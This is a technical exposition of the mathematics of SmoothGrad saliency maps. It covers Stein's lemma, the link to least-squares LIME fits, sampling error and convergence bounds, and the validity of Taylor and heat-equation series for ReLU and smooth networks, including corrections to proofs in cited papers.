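For Gaussian noise ε with mean 0 and variance σ², Stein's lemma gives E[ε f(x + ε)] = σ² E[f′(x + ε)]. The expectation on the right, E[f′(x + ε)], is the expected SmoothGrad map. *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (2026) gives the lemma under its older name, Bonnet's theorem.

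The identity shows how much noise is needed to remove a fluctuation. Smoothing multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). For the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) from the first section, noise of σ = 0.001 reduces the swing of the slope only from 10 to about 6 in each direction, but σ = 0.01 reduces it to practically zero. A wave of frequency 1 loses only 0.005% of its height at σ = 0.01. Any trace of the ripple in a map computed at σ = 0.01 must therefore come from using too few samples.

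More samples reduce the map's error as an estimate of the smoothed score's gradient. They don't bring the map closer to the plain gradient, because the difference between the two gradients depends on σ.

The identity holds only for signed gradients. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average and note that the result is then no longer the gradient of the smoothed score. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, half of the noisy gradients are 1 and half are −1. Their signed average is 0, which is the slope of the smoothed score at its minimum, while their average absolute value is 1.

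With several features, the averaged absolute gradient may not be the gradient of any function. The score f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁), so the expected absolute gradient is (m(x₂), m(x₁)), where m(t) = E|t + ε| for a single noise value ε. In the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of the first entry with respect to x₂ equals the derivative of the second entry with respect to x₁. Here these derivatives are m′(x₂) and m′(x₁), which differ whenever x₁ and x₂ do. The map can still rank features by sensitivity, even though it isn't the gradient of any score. The same example shows that the averaged squared gradient may not be the gradient of any function either.

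### Scores with jumps

Integration by parts works only if f equals the integral of its derivative, up to a constant, along lines parallel to the coordinate axes. Such a function is called absolutely continuous on those lines. Continuity alone is not enough, although the counterexamples are artificial. ReLU networks have the property because their score along any line is continuous and consists of finitely many straight pieces. The gradient is undefined at the kinks, but a noisy copy of the input lands on a kink with probability zero.

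A step function does not have the property. Let H(x) be 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, so every noisy gradient is zero and so is their average, for any n. But the smoothed score rises gradually from 0 to 1, with a slope of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 at the step when σ = 1. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use this example to warn against averaging gradients in robot control, where contact between objects creates jumps. They point out that the sampled gradients also have zero variance, so the error cannot be detected from the sample.

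Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use Stein's lemma to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model to the scores of perturbed inputs. Their version of the lemma requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite expected magnitude. The step function meets this condition, but at the step with σ = 1, the two sides of the lemma are 0.399 and 0. The condition is therefore too weak, and their main theorem has the same problem because it places no condition on f. Sarpong and Commey require local integrability and a gradient of at most polynomial growth, but the step function meets those requirements too.

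*A Regularized Online Newton Method for Stochastic Convex Bandits* (2025) states the lemma correctly, as an equality for absolutely continuous functions and only an inequality otherwise. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) extends the lemma to functions with jumps by using the distributional derivative, which puts an infinitely narrow spike of area 1 at the step. This extension does not help SmoothGrad, because backpropagation never returns the spike.

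These gaps matter when f is the predicted label instead of a score, or when a network rounds its activations. They do not affect the networks that Agarwal and colleagues tested, or image classifiers with ordinary continuous layers.

A continuous score can cause similar trouble if it is steep enough. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 along a ramp of width 0.001, and x lies in the middle of the ramp with σ = 1. The slope of the smoothed score is again about 0.399, and the identity holds. But a noisy copy lands on the ramp with a probability of only 0.0004. With 50 copies, the average gradient is zero in about 98% of runs and usually 20 in the rest. The estimator is correct on average, but almost every run gives the same wrong answer, which Suh and colleagues call empirical bias.

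### The noise average as a linear fit

The first step of the derivation never differentiates f. It expresses the slope of the smoothed score through the scores of the noisy copies. If a = x + ε is a noisy copy and the noise has an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the general form is

∇f_σ(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the score. For SmoothGrad's noise, Σ = σ²I, and each feature's attribution is its covariance with the score divided by σ². A feature receives a large attribution if the score tends to be higher in the copies where that feature is higher.

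Agarwal and colleagues obtain the same expression from a variant of LIME. They call the variant continuous LIME, or C-LIME. It draws noisy copies from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad, records their scores, and fits the linear function b + w·(a − x) by minimising

E[(f(a) − b − w·(a − x))²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)], because a − x averages to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero then gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)), so w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). When Stein's lemma holds, this w is the expected SmoothGrad map.

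The result means that SmoothGrad's limit is also the slope of the linear function that best fits the score, by least squares, over the whole cloud of noisy copies. The fit's constant term is the smoothed score. The plain gradient is the slope of the best linear fit in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood of x. SmoothGrad and the least-squares fit disagree for the step function, where the fit has slope 0.399 but SmoothGrad returns zero.

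Unlike C-LIME, the default implementation of ordinary LIME divides features into intervals and weights perturbed inputs by their distance from x. The original proposal also selects a few features before fitting, so a standard LIME explanation need not resemble a SmoothGrad map. A common modification adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights to the fit. Agarwal and colleagues show that the solution then becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). When Σ = σ²I, the penalty multiplies every attribution by σ²/(σ² + λ) and leaves their ranking unchanged.

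The covariance form is also linear in f, so the expected map for the difference between two class scores equals the difference between their expected maps. This no longer holds once each map is scaled to its own maximum for display.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the agreement on three tabular datasets: 1,000 simulated points with two features, bankruptcy data on 10,503 Polish companies with 15 financial features, and 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features. For each dataset, they trained a small network with ten units per hidden layer and the ELU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They computed both explanations for every test input with σ² = 1 and averaged the distance between them (the sum of absolute differences). The distance shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and they judged the explanations equivalent at only 100 perturbations on all three datasets. On the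 bankruptcy data, the methods needed fewer perturbations to agree when there was less noise. They needed more for a network trained only to 86% accuracy than for one trained to 96%.

This number does not apply to images. A least-squares fit with d weights and a constant term needs at least d + 1 samples to have a unique solution, which is 16 for the bankruptcy data and 150,529 for a 224 × 224 colour image. SmoothGrad has no such minimum, because each backward pass returns a derivative for every feature.

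The difference is largest for a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where every noisy gradient equals w and SmoothGrad is exact with a single copy. The covariance form can also be estimated directly, by averaging εᵢ(f(x + ε) − f(x))/σ² over the copies, but each term then has variance ‖w‖² + wᵢ² for feature i. If all 150,528 weights of an image classifier are equal, 50 copies leave a standard error of about 55 times the attribution itself. This estimate uses only values of f, so it is still useful when a model's gradients are unavailable or its score has jumps. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends it for both cases and adds that it is unbiased for the smoothed function's gradient but biased for the original function's.

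Suh and colleagues found that averaged gradients can be noisier than estimates based on function values when a continuous function is very steep or chaotic.

### Sampling error

Each noisy gradient equals the expected map plus a random deviation that averages to zero. The squared length of the mean deviation contains products of deviations from different copies, and these products vanish on average because the copies are independent. What remains is

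E‖SG(x) − ∇f_σ(x)‖² = (1/n) Σᵢ Var(∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ).

The mean squared error of an average over n noisy copies is the total variance of the noisy gradients divided by n. For a single feature, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of its derivative across copies. This is about 14% of s at the common setting of n = 50, 10% at n = 100, and 7% at n = 200. The slow decline fits the observation by Smilkov and colleagues that maps change little beyond 50 copies.

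If a pixel's average derivative is one tenth of s, the standard error at n = 50, which is 14% of s, is larger than the attribution itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the attribution would take 10,000 copies. Pixels whose derivative fluctuates strongly around a small mean therefore keep some speckle long after the map has stopped changing visibly.

For the score 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ at the input (0.5, 0.5), the expected map is (1, 0), and both derivatives have a standard deviation of 1. Each entry of a map averaged over 50 noisy copies will typically be off by about 0.14, so x₂ will get a small positive or negative attribution purely by chance.

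Users can estimate these errors without extra backward passes. VarGrad, the variance of the same noisy gradients, gives a standard error of √(VarGrad/(n − 1)) for each feature. In the previous section's five-copy example, feature B had a mean of 0 and a VarGrad of 7.2, so its standard error is 1.3. Five copies therefore can't establish that its true average is close to zero. This estimate fails for jumps and very steep ramps, where the sampled gradients may show no variance.

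Agarwal and colleagues give a guarantee that holds before anyone has drawn a sample. If the length of the gradient never exceeds G, the whole map lies within distance ε of its expectation with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ C(G/ε)² ln(d/δ).

Here ε is the permitted error (not the noise), d is the number of features, and C is an unspecified constant. Halving ε quadruples the number of copies needed, but that number grows only logarithmically with d.

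The printed proof does not establish this. It requires each feature's error to be at most ε/√d, and then applies a standard bound to each feature separately. With errors that small, the bound would need about d times as many copies as the formula states. The formula can be saved by treating the gradient as a whole. The total variance cannot exceed G², so the expected distance is at most G/√n for any number of features. Replacing one of the n gradients moves the average by at most 2G/n, and McDiarmid's inequality then gives

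‖SG(x) − ∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ (G/√n)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of features has disappeared altogether. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) uses a similar concentration argument for averaged gradients in optimisation.

Such guarantees are too conservative for choosing n. With δ = 0.05, the error bound is 0.49G at 50 copies, and reducing it to 0.1G takes about 1,190 copies. G is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be much larger than the slopes around a particular image. Agarwal and colleagues also found that their networks needed far fewer perturbations than the theory suggests.

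Their bound for C-LIME is much larger. It grows at least in proportion to d and also when σ becomes very small, although the experiments showed faster convergence with less noise. They suspect their worst-case analysis is responsible.

### Convergence of averaged LRP maps

The same 1/√n rate applies to other attribution maps averaged over noisy copies, but the constant in front of it can differ. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* derives such constants for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent values from a range of width r lies within

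r√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of its expectation with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the gradient of a ReLU network, the paper bounds r by twice the product of the layers' weight norms, which can be very large. For LRP-β, a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, the bound does not depend on the weights. The parameter β sets the influence of the negative contributions. With β = 0, only positive contributions count, and r is 1.

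The guarantee does not depend on the weights, but it is too loose to be informative. With r = 1, n = 50 and δ = 0.05, it allows an error of 0.19 per pixel. The attributions in such a map sum to at most 1, so a typical pixel in a large image has a value thousands of times smaller than the permitted error. For β = 1, the bound on r quadruples with every added layer and reaches 786,432 for a ten-layer network.

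The experiments are more useful. They cover the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet and three networks. For each image, the researchers computed two independent averages of 25, 50 or 100 maps and measured the distance between them. Without rescaling, the distances were about 50 to 78,000 times larger for gradient-based maps than for LRP maps. Much of this gap comes from the methods' different numerical scales. The table shows the gap that remains after scaling each averaged map to length 1, for averages of 50 maps with Gaussian noise. Each entry is the median distance for squared gradients divided by the median distance for an LRP variant, so values above 1 mean that LRP converged faster. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions and approaches LRP-β with β = 0 as γ grows.

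| Network | LRP-β, β = 0 | LRP-β, β = 1 | LRP-γ, γ = 1000 | LRP-γ, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

LRP-β with β = 0 keeps a clear advantage, but LRP-γ converged more slowly than the squared gradient on the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. The comparison uses squared gradients, so it applies to SmoothGrad-Squared and not to the signed average. Squaring may slow convergence, because a few copies with very large gradients can dominate the mean. The unscaled results also suggest this, since squared gradients fell further behind LRP-β as the number of copies grew, while gradient times input kept roughly the same distance.

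Faster convergence saves computation but is not evidence of a better explanation, because a map that ignored the input would converge after one noisy copy.

### How fast the expected map changes with the input

The expected SmoothGrad map changes gradually even where the plain gradient jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state that the expected map is Lipschitz with constant G/(2σ), so moving the input by a distance h changes it by at most Gh/(2σ).

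A simple example contradicts this constant. The score f(x) = G|x| has gradient −G to the left of zero and G to the right, so its slope never exceeds G in magnitude. Its expected SmoothGrad value is G(2Φ(x/σ) − 1), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below t. The slope of this expected value at x = 0 is 2G/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.80G/σ, which is above the claimed maximum of 0.5G/σ. The score f is a ReLU network with two hidden units, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

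The error is in a lemma in the paper's appendix. Let p and q be the densities of the noisy copies around two inputs x and y. The difference between the two expected maps is ∫ ∇f(z)(p(z) − q(z)) dz, and its length is at most G ∫|p(z) − q(z)| dz. The proof sets the integral in this bound equal to the total variation distance between p and q and then applies Pinsker's inequality. But the total variation distance in Pinsker's inequality is half that integral, so the proof's bound is too small by a factor of 2.

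The corrected argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which equals ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) for these two Gaussians. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence, which is ‖x − y‖/(2σ). The integral is twice the total variation distance, so the expected map is Lipschitz with constant G/σ. Computing the integral exactly lowers the constant to √(2/π)·G/σ ≈ 0.80G/σ. No smaller constant works for all functions, because G|x| attains this one.

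The main conclusion of Agarwal and colleagues still holds after the correction. More noise makes the expected map more stable, and the constant does not depend on the number of features. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) cites a looser constant for Gaussian smoothing, equivalent to G√d/σ, which is nearly 500 times the sharp value for a 224 × 224 colour image. But the number of features does affect how far smoothing can move the score itself. The same paper bounds the difference between f_σ and f by the equivalent of Gσ√d.

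Agarwal and colleagues also measured stability on their three datasets. They created ten neighbours of each test input by adding noise of variance 0.01, and recorded the largest difference between the input's explanation and those of its neighbours. This difference fell towards zero for both SmoothGrad and C-LIME as the number of perturbations grew. SmoothGrad settled after about 200 perturbations, at a lower level than C-LIME. These tests varied only the input and did not measure whether retraining the network changes the maps.

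With few noisy copies, sampling error can make the averaged map change more between nearby inputs than the expected map does. For the score 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and σ = 0.1, moving from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.49, 0.50) changes each entry of the expected map by only 0.11. If each map uses 50 fresh noise vectors, the difference between the maps has a standard error of 0.20 per entry, almost twice the true change. Using the same 50 noise vectors for both inputs reduces the standard error to about 0.07, because most copies stay on the same side of the border x₁ = x₂ and their contributions to the difference cancel.

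## Can the noise average be written as a Taylor series, and when is that series valid?

If the class score f has enough derivatives, a Taylor series can express SmoothGrad's expected map using only derivatives at x, which shows how the noise level changes the map. Most image classifiers don't have a score that is smooth enough for this. Seo, Choe and colleagues derived the series in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* and concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth and that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient.

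### Deriving the series

With a single feature, let g = f′ be the gradient. Its Taylor expansion around x, evaluated at the noisy copy x + ε, is

g(x + ε) = g(x) + g′(x)ε + g″(x)ε²/2 + g‴(x)ε³/6 + …

1. Average over the noise. The derivatives at x are fixed numbers, so only the powers of ε need averaging.
2. Drop the odd powers. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so ε, ε³ and all other odd powers average to zero.
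3. Insert the even moments. The mean of ε² is σ², the mean of ε⁴ is 3σ⁴, and in general the mean of ε²ᵖ is (2p)! σ²ᵖ/(2ᵖ p!).

The factor (2p)! cancels the same factorial in the Taylor series, which leaves

E[g(x + ε)] = g(x) + (σ²/2) g″(x) + (σ²/2)² g⁗(x)/2! + …

With several features, the expansion also contains mixed products such as ε₁ε₂. The noise on different features is independent, so a product has a nonzero mean only if every feature occurs in it an even number of times. Seo and colleagues keep track of this with a multi-index s = (s₁, …, s_d), which lists how often each feature occurs. |s| is the sum of the entries, s! is the product of their factorials, and Dˢ is the corresponding partial derivative. For a large sample count n, their first theorem gives

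SG(x) ≈ ∇f(x) + Σₛ (Dˢ∇f(x)/s!) Πₘ [sₘ! σ^(sₘ) / (2^(sₘ/2) (sₘ/2)!)] + R.

The sum covers all s with only even entries and a total |s| from 2 to a chosen order l, and R is the remainder.

This formula becomes much shorter when the noise level is the same for every feature. The factorials sₘ! cancel s!. Writing s = 2r and collecting the terms with |r| = p then gives (σ²/2)ᵖ Σᵣ D²ʳ∇f(x)/r!. Let Δ be the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each feature. Expanding its p-th power with the multinomial theorem gives Δᵖ = Σᵣ (p!/r!) D²ʳ, so the series becomes

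E[∇f(x + ε)] = Σₚ (σ²/2)ᵖ Δᵖ∇f(x)/p!, with p = 0, 1, 2, …

The p = 0 term is the plain gradient, and the other terms are corrections. The Laplacian of a gradient entry is positive where the entry's value at x is below its average over nearby points, so the first correction there raises the entry towards that average.

If the gradient is a polynomial, the series has finitely many terms and is exact at any noise level. *Analytic Solutions of the Heat Equation* (Papanicolaou, Kallitsi and Smyrlis, 2019) lists the Gaussian averages of the first few powers. For example, the average of x⁴ is x⁴ + 6σ²x² + 3σ⁴.

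Seo and colleagues call computing the series directly intractable for a real network, and they did not test the series numerically. The first correction alone needs d second derivatives for each of the d gradient entries, which is about 72 billion second derivatives for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels.

### The assumptions and the remainder

The theorem requires l ≥ 2 and a score with l + 2 continuous derivatives on a closed ball that contains x and every noisy copy. It also requires n to be large enough for the sample averages of the noise powers to be close to their expectations. Under these conditions, Seo and colleagues bound the remainder approximately by

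Σₛ (C/s!) Πₘ [2^(sₘ/2) σ^(sₘ) Γ((sₘ + 1)/2)/√π],

where the sum covers all s with |s| = l + 1. C is the largest absolute value that any partial derivative of the gradient of order l + 1 reaches on the ball, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Each factor in the product is the mean of |εₘ| raised to the power sₘ. The multinomial theorem therefore turns the whole bound into

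C · E[(|ε₁| + … + |ε_d|)^(l+1)]/(l + 1)!.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, the lower end of the range Smilkov and colleagues recommend. For a 299 × 299 colour image, the absolute noise values add up to about 21,400. With l = 2, the bound is about 1.6 trillion times C. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require all third derivatives of the gradient to stay below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

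Two of the assumptions also conflict. The theorem requires n to be large and all n copies to stay inside a fixed ball, but Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so the probability that they all stay inside falls towards zero as n grows. In practice, a very large ball avoids this conflict. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) notes that Gaussian noise in many dimensions approaches a uniform distribution on a sphere of radius σ√d. For the 299 × 299 image, this radius is about 52, and the lengths of individual noise vectors vary around it by only about 0.07. A ball of radius 53 would therefore hold every copy in any realistic sample, but C would then be the maximum over a region that extends as far from x as an image with every pixel value changed by 0.1.

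The series can be accurate even when the noisy image is far from the original. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1 along any fixed direction, however many pixels the image has. If the score is a wave sin(ω·x), where the vector ω gives its frequency for each feature, the accuracy depends on ‖ω‖σ and not separately on d. The number of pixels matters when the score depends on many of them at once. If every entry of ω is 0.03, a single pixel barely affects the wave, but ‖ω‖ is about 15.5 and ‖ω‖σ is about 1.6.

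A bound that reflects this follows from the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads through a material. Let t = σ²/2 be the time and g the temperature at the start. The temperature at time t is then the average of g over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and its rate of change is its own Laplacian. Applying Taylor's theorem to t instead of x shows that the error after P − 1 corrections is at most

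(σ²/2)ᴾ/P! · sup|Δᴾg|,

where sup is the largest value over all inputs. This bound needs no ball, but the derivatives have to stay bounded everywhere, because the noise can reach any input.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Smilkov and colleagues described SmoothGrad as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Seo and colleagues objected that, if so, its Taylor series should contain a term for the smoothing effect. They found only the plain gradient and higher derivatives in the series, and concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth.

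The score f(x) = sin(kx) shows why this does not follow. Its gradient is k cos(kx), and each application of the Laplacian multiplies the gradient by −k². The series is therefore the gradient times

1 − k²σ²/2 + (k²σ²/2)²/2! − (k²σ²/2)³/3! + … = exp(−k²σ²/2).

This is the smoothing factor from the previous section. The whole series, rather than any single term, represents the smoothing. The same holds for any sum of such waves. The conclusion also follows without a series, because the expected map is the gradient of the smoothed score. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe SmoothGrad as a Monte Carlo estimate for a noise-smoothed model.

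The objection does apply to the series when it stops after a few terms. The table shows the factor by which each version multiplies the gradient.

| kσ | Exact factor | One correction | Two corrections | Three corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8825 | 0.875 | 0.8828 | 0.8825 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 0.011 | −3.5 | 6.6 | −8.6 |

At kσ = 0.5, the series with one correction has an error of 0.0075, just under the heat-equation bound of 0.0078. At kσ = 3, smoothing removes almost 99% of the wave, but the series with one correction reverses the wave's sign and makes it 3.5 times its original size. The series still converges, but it takes twelve corrections to come within 0.1 of the exact factor, and the twelfth contains the 25th derivative of the score.

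A truncated series is therefore accurate only for the parts of the gradient that noise hardly changes, and it fails for the fluctuations that SmoothGrad is supposed to remove. With one correction term, the series multiplies a wave sin(kx) by 1 − k²σ²/2. This amplifies every wave with kσ above 2, while true smoothing reduces such waves to less than 14% of their height. For the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) at σ = 0.01, the factor is −49, although true smoothing practically removes the ripple.

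Seo and colleagues also conjecture that higher derivatives of the score are related to sensible explanations, since SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps look better than plain gradient maps. The sine example suggests that SmoothGrad maps look better for a simpler reason, which is that the higher derivatives in the series cancel fast waves in the gradient. They can do this without carrying useful information of their own.

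### When the series converges

The sine series converges at every noise level, which is unusual even among smooth functions. In *Summability of solutions of the heat equation with inhomogeneous thermal conductivity*, Balser and Loday-Richaud (2009) write the solution of the one-dimensional heat equation as the same series, with t in place of σ²/2. In their example, the starting function is 1/(1 − z), whose derivative of order 2j at zero is (2j)!. This grows much faster than the j! in the denominator of the series, so the series diverges for every t other than zero, even though the function has a convergent Taylor series near zero.

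That function is infinite at z = 1, so it could not be the gradient of a classifier. The score f(x) = arctan(x) causes the same problem without being infinite anywhere. It is a smooth S-shaped function with gradient 1/(1 + x²). At x = 0, the series for its noise average is

1 − σ² + 3σ⁴ − 15σ⁶ + 105σ⁸ − …

The coefficients grow so fast that the series diverges for every positive σ, even though the average itself is between 0 and 1.

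A divergent series can still approximate the average well when σ is small. At σ = 0.2, the first three partial sums after the plain gradient are 0.9600, 0.9648 and 0.9638, and the true average is 0.9640. The corrections shrink until about the twelfth and then grow, so it is best to stop early. At σ = 1, the partial sums are 0, 3 and −12, while the true average is 0.656. A series that gets more accurate as σ shrinks, but does not converge at any fixed σ, is called an asymptotic expansion. *A generalisation of the Cauchy-Kovalevskaia theorem* (2007) shows that Sofia Kovalevskaya's classic divergent solution of the heat equation is an asymptotic expansion of a true solution.

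According to *Summability of formal solutions of linear partial differential equations* (2013), the solution in one dimension has a convergent series for small t if and only if the starting function is entire, meaning that its Taylor series converges for all complex numbers z, and grows no faster than A·exp(B|z|²) for some constants A and B. For the series to converge at all noise levels, the function must be entire and of order at most 2, as Papanicolaou and colleagues show. A function that grows like exp(|z|ᵃ) has order a, so the sine has order 1. The gradient of arctan is not entire, because it is infinite at the complex numbers i and −i.

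Complex numbers matter even for a classifier with real inputs. The series uses derivatives of every order, and the higher derivatives at a real input reflect how the function behaves at nearby complex inputs.

Smooth activation functions rarely meet the condition. The softplus function log(1 + exp(βx))/β, a smooth approximation to the ReLU, has the gradient 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), which is infinite at x = iπ/β. For a single GELU unit, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below it, the series for the gradient converges when σ is below 1. Stacking two GELU units breaks the growth condition, because their composition can grow like the exponential of an exponential. For a deep network with smooth activations, the series is therefore usually asymptotic at best.

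### Why the series fails for ReLU networks

For a ReLU network the series converges, but usually to the wrong value. For example, f(x) = max(0, x) has gradient 1 at x = 0.1 and every higher derivative is zero, so the series gives exactly 1 at any order. With σ = 0.2, the true average is the probability that a noisy copy is positive, which is 0.69. The remaining 31% land to the left of the kink, where the gradient is zero. The series misses this because the derivatives at 0.1 don't depend on the kink.

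The same happens in any ReLU network when x lies inside a linear region. All corrections are zero, so the series predicts that SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient map and that VarGrad is zero everywhere. Seo and colleagues' own figures contradict both predictions. Their SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps for Inception v3, a ReLU network, computed with 50 noisy copies and σ = 0.025, differ clearly from the gradient map. This doesn't refute their theorems, because a ReLU score is not smooth on a ball that crosses region borders and so does not satisfy the assumptions. But for the same reason, the theorems can't explain these maps.

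They assume that the network applies a squashing function such as the softmax before returning the score. Because the softmax is curved, the higher derivatives within a linear region are not all zero. But these derivatives capture only the curvature of the softmax and still leave out the jumps in the gradient at the borders between regions.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise smooth. They defend the expansion by citing results that a neural network can approximate any smooth function. But two functions can be close even when their derivatives are far apart. Adding the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) changes a score by at most 0.01, but changes its third derivative by up to 10 million.

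### Smooth replacements for the ReLU

Another option is to replace the ReLUs with a smooth function and expand the new network. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that the Taylor expansion does not apply to ReLU networks, and they propose using networks with softplus activations to gain insight into ReLU networks. Softplus follows the ReLU more closely as its parameter β increases. The gap between the two is largest at the kink, where it equals log(2)/β.

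For the expected SmoothGrad map, such a replacement can be very accurate. By Stein's lemma, the expected map equals E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ², which depends only on the values of f. If two scores never differ by more than δ, the difference between their expected maps has length at most √(2/π)·δ/σ ≈ 0.8δ/σ. This bound holds for any number of features, even if the plain gradients of the two scores are completely different.

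This guarantee does not cover the series, because the series uses derivatives at a single input. The table compares the ReLU with three versions of softplus, again at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2.

| Activation | Plain gradient | True noise average | One correction | Two corrections | Three corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 2 | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.731 | 0.648 | 0.549 | 0.796 | 0.418 |
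| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.991 | 0.084 | −60.3 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.691 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 2 the series works very well, but the softplus function is so smooth that its noise average is far from the ReLU's. At β = 100 the two noise averages agree to three decimals, but the series is useless. If β grows further while the number of corrections stays fixed, every correction eventually shrinks to zero and the series returns to the wrong answer of 1. At this noise level, a softplus network therefore can't be both smooth enough for the series to work and close enough to the ReLU network.

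Softplus also differs from input noise in that it smooths each unit separately, and the effects combine through the layers. Torop and colleagues note that the known link between softplus and Gaussian-like smoothing of the gradient covers only a single neuron without bias. They showed the difference with a six-layer ReLU network that had memorised the function Kx₁x₂ of two features, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. The mixed second derivative equals K in each quadrant, so a method that weights all directions equally should give the average, 2.5, at the origin. Gaussian smoothing gave approximately this value for every noise variance above about 0.003, whereas the softplus version reached it only in a narrow range of β somewhere between 100 and about 3,000.

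Their own method, SmoothHess, leaves the network unchanged and computes the Hessian of the smoothed score. Averaging the Hessians of the noisy copies would not work, because each of them is zero. SmoothHess instead multiplies each noise vector by the gradient at its copy, averages these products and divides by σ²:

H_σ(x) = E[ε ∇f(x + ε)ᵀ]/σ².

For the single ReLU at x = 0.1 with σ = 0.2, this method gives 1.76 as the rate at which the expected SmoothGrad value changes with x. Moving the input from 0.1 to 0.12 should therefore raise the value by about 0.035, and the actual increase is 0.034. The method uses the same gradients as SmoothGrad, so one set of backward passes provides both the SmoothGrad value and the Hessian estimate. However, the Hessian has d² entries, roughly 10¹⁰ for ImageNet.

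Together, the two results give a second-order Taylor expansion in the displacement from x, which is different from the series in σ. Torop and colleagues tested how well it predicts a network's score at random points within a given radius of the input. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.25, the mean squared error was 0.30 with the plain gradient, 0.013 with SmoothGrad, and 0.001 with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together. The second-order expansion of the best softplus network had an error of 0.002, even though they tried more than 100 values of β and only three of σ. They matched the noise to the radius, setting σ to at most the radius divided by √d. For a radius of 1, this limit is about 0.018, well below the usual SmoothGrad setting. The advantage over the plain gradient is partly due to the test itself, which covers a larger neighbourhood than the infinitely small one the plain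 gradient describes.

Smoothing first also makes the series in σ valid. Start from the score smoothed at some level σ₀ and add more noise until the level is σ. The series becomes

E[∇f(x + ε)] = Σₚ ((σ² − σ₀²)/2)ᵖ Δᵖ∇f_σ₀(x)/p!.

The series converges for any ReLU network as long as σ² − σ₀² is less than σ₀², so the noise variance can nearly double. This holds because a Gaussian average is a smooth function of its variance, even for complex variances with positive real part. For the single ReLU, going from σ₀ = 0.18 to σ = 0.2 gives 0.711 without a correction, 0.688 with one and 0.692 with two, against the true value of 0.691. The series cannot start from zero noise, because the allowed increase there is zero.

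### VarGrad and the Hessian

Seo and colleagues apply the same method to VarGrad, the variance of the noisy gradients. The gradient at x is the same constant in every noisy gradient, and constants do not affect a variance. The first term that varies for feature i is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼεⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the entry of the Hessian in row i and column j. The noise values are independent, so for small noise

VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ².

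VarGrad for feature i is therefore σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i of the Hessian, plus higher-order terms. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁² + x₁x₂, the Hessian's rows are (6, 1) and (1, 0), so the VarGrad values are 37σ² and σ². These values are exact because the Hessian is constant. The second feature's diagonal entry is 0, so its VarGrad value comes entirely from its interaction with the first.

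The claim that VarGrad is independent of the gradient is correct in the sense that adding a linear function to the score shifts the gradient by a constant and leaves VarGrad unchanged. Adding 50x₂ to the example's score raises the second gradient entry by 50, but the VarGrad values are still 37σ² and σ². This holds for any score and does not need a Taylor series.

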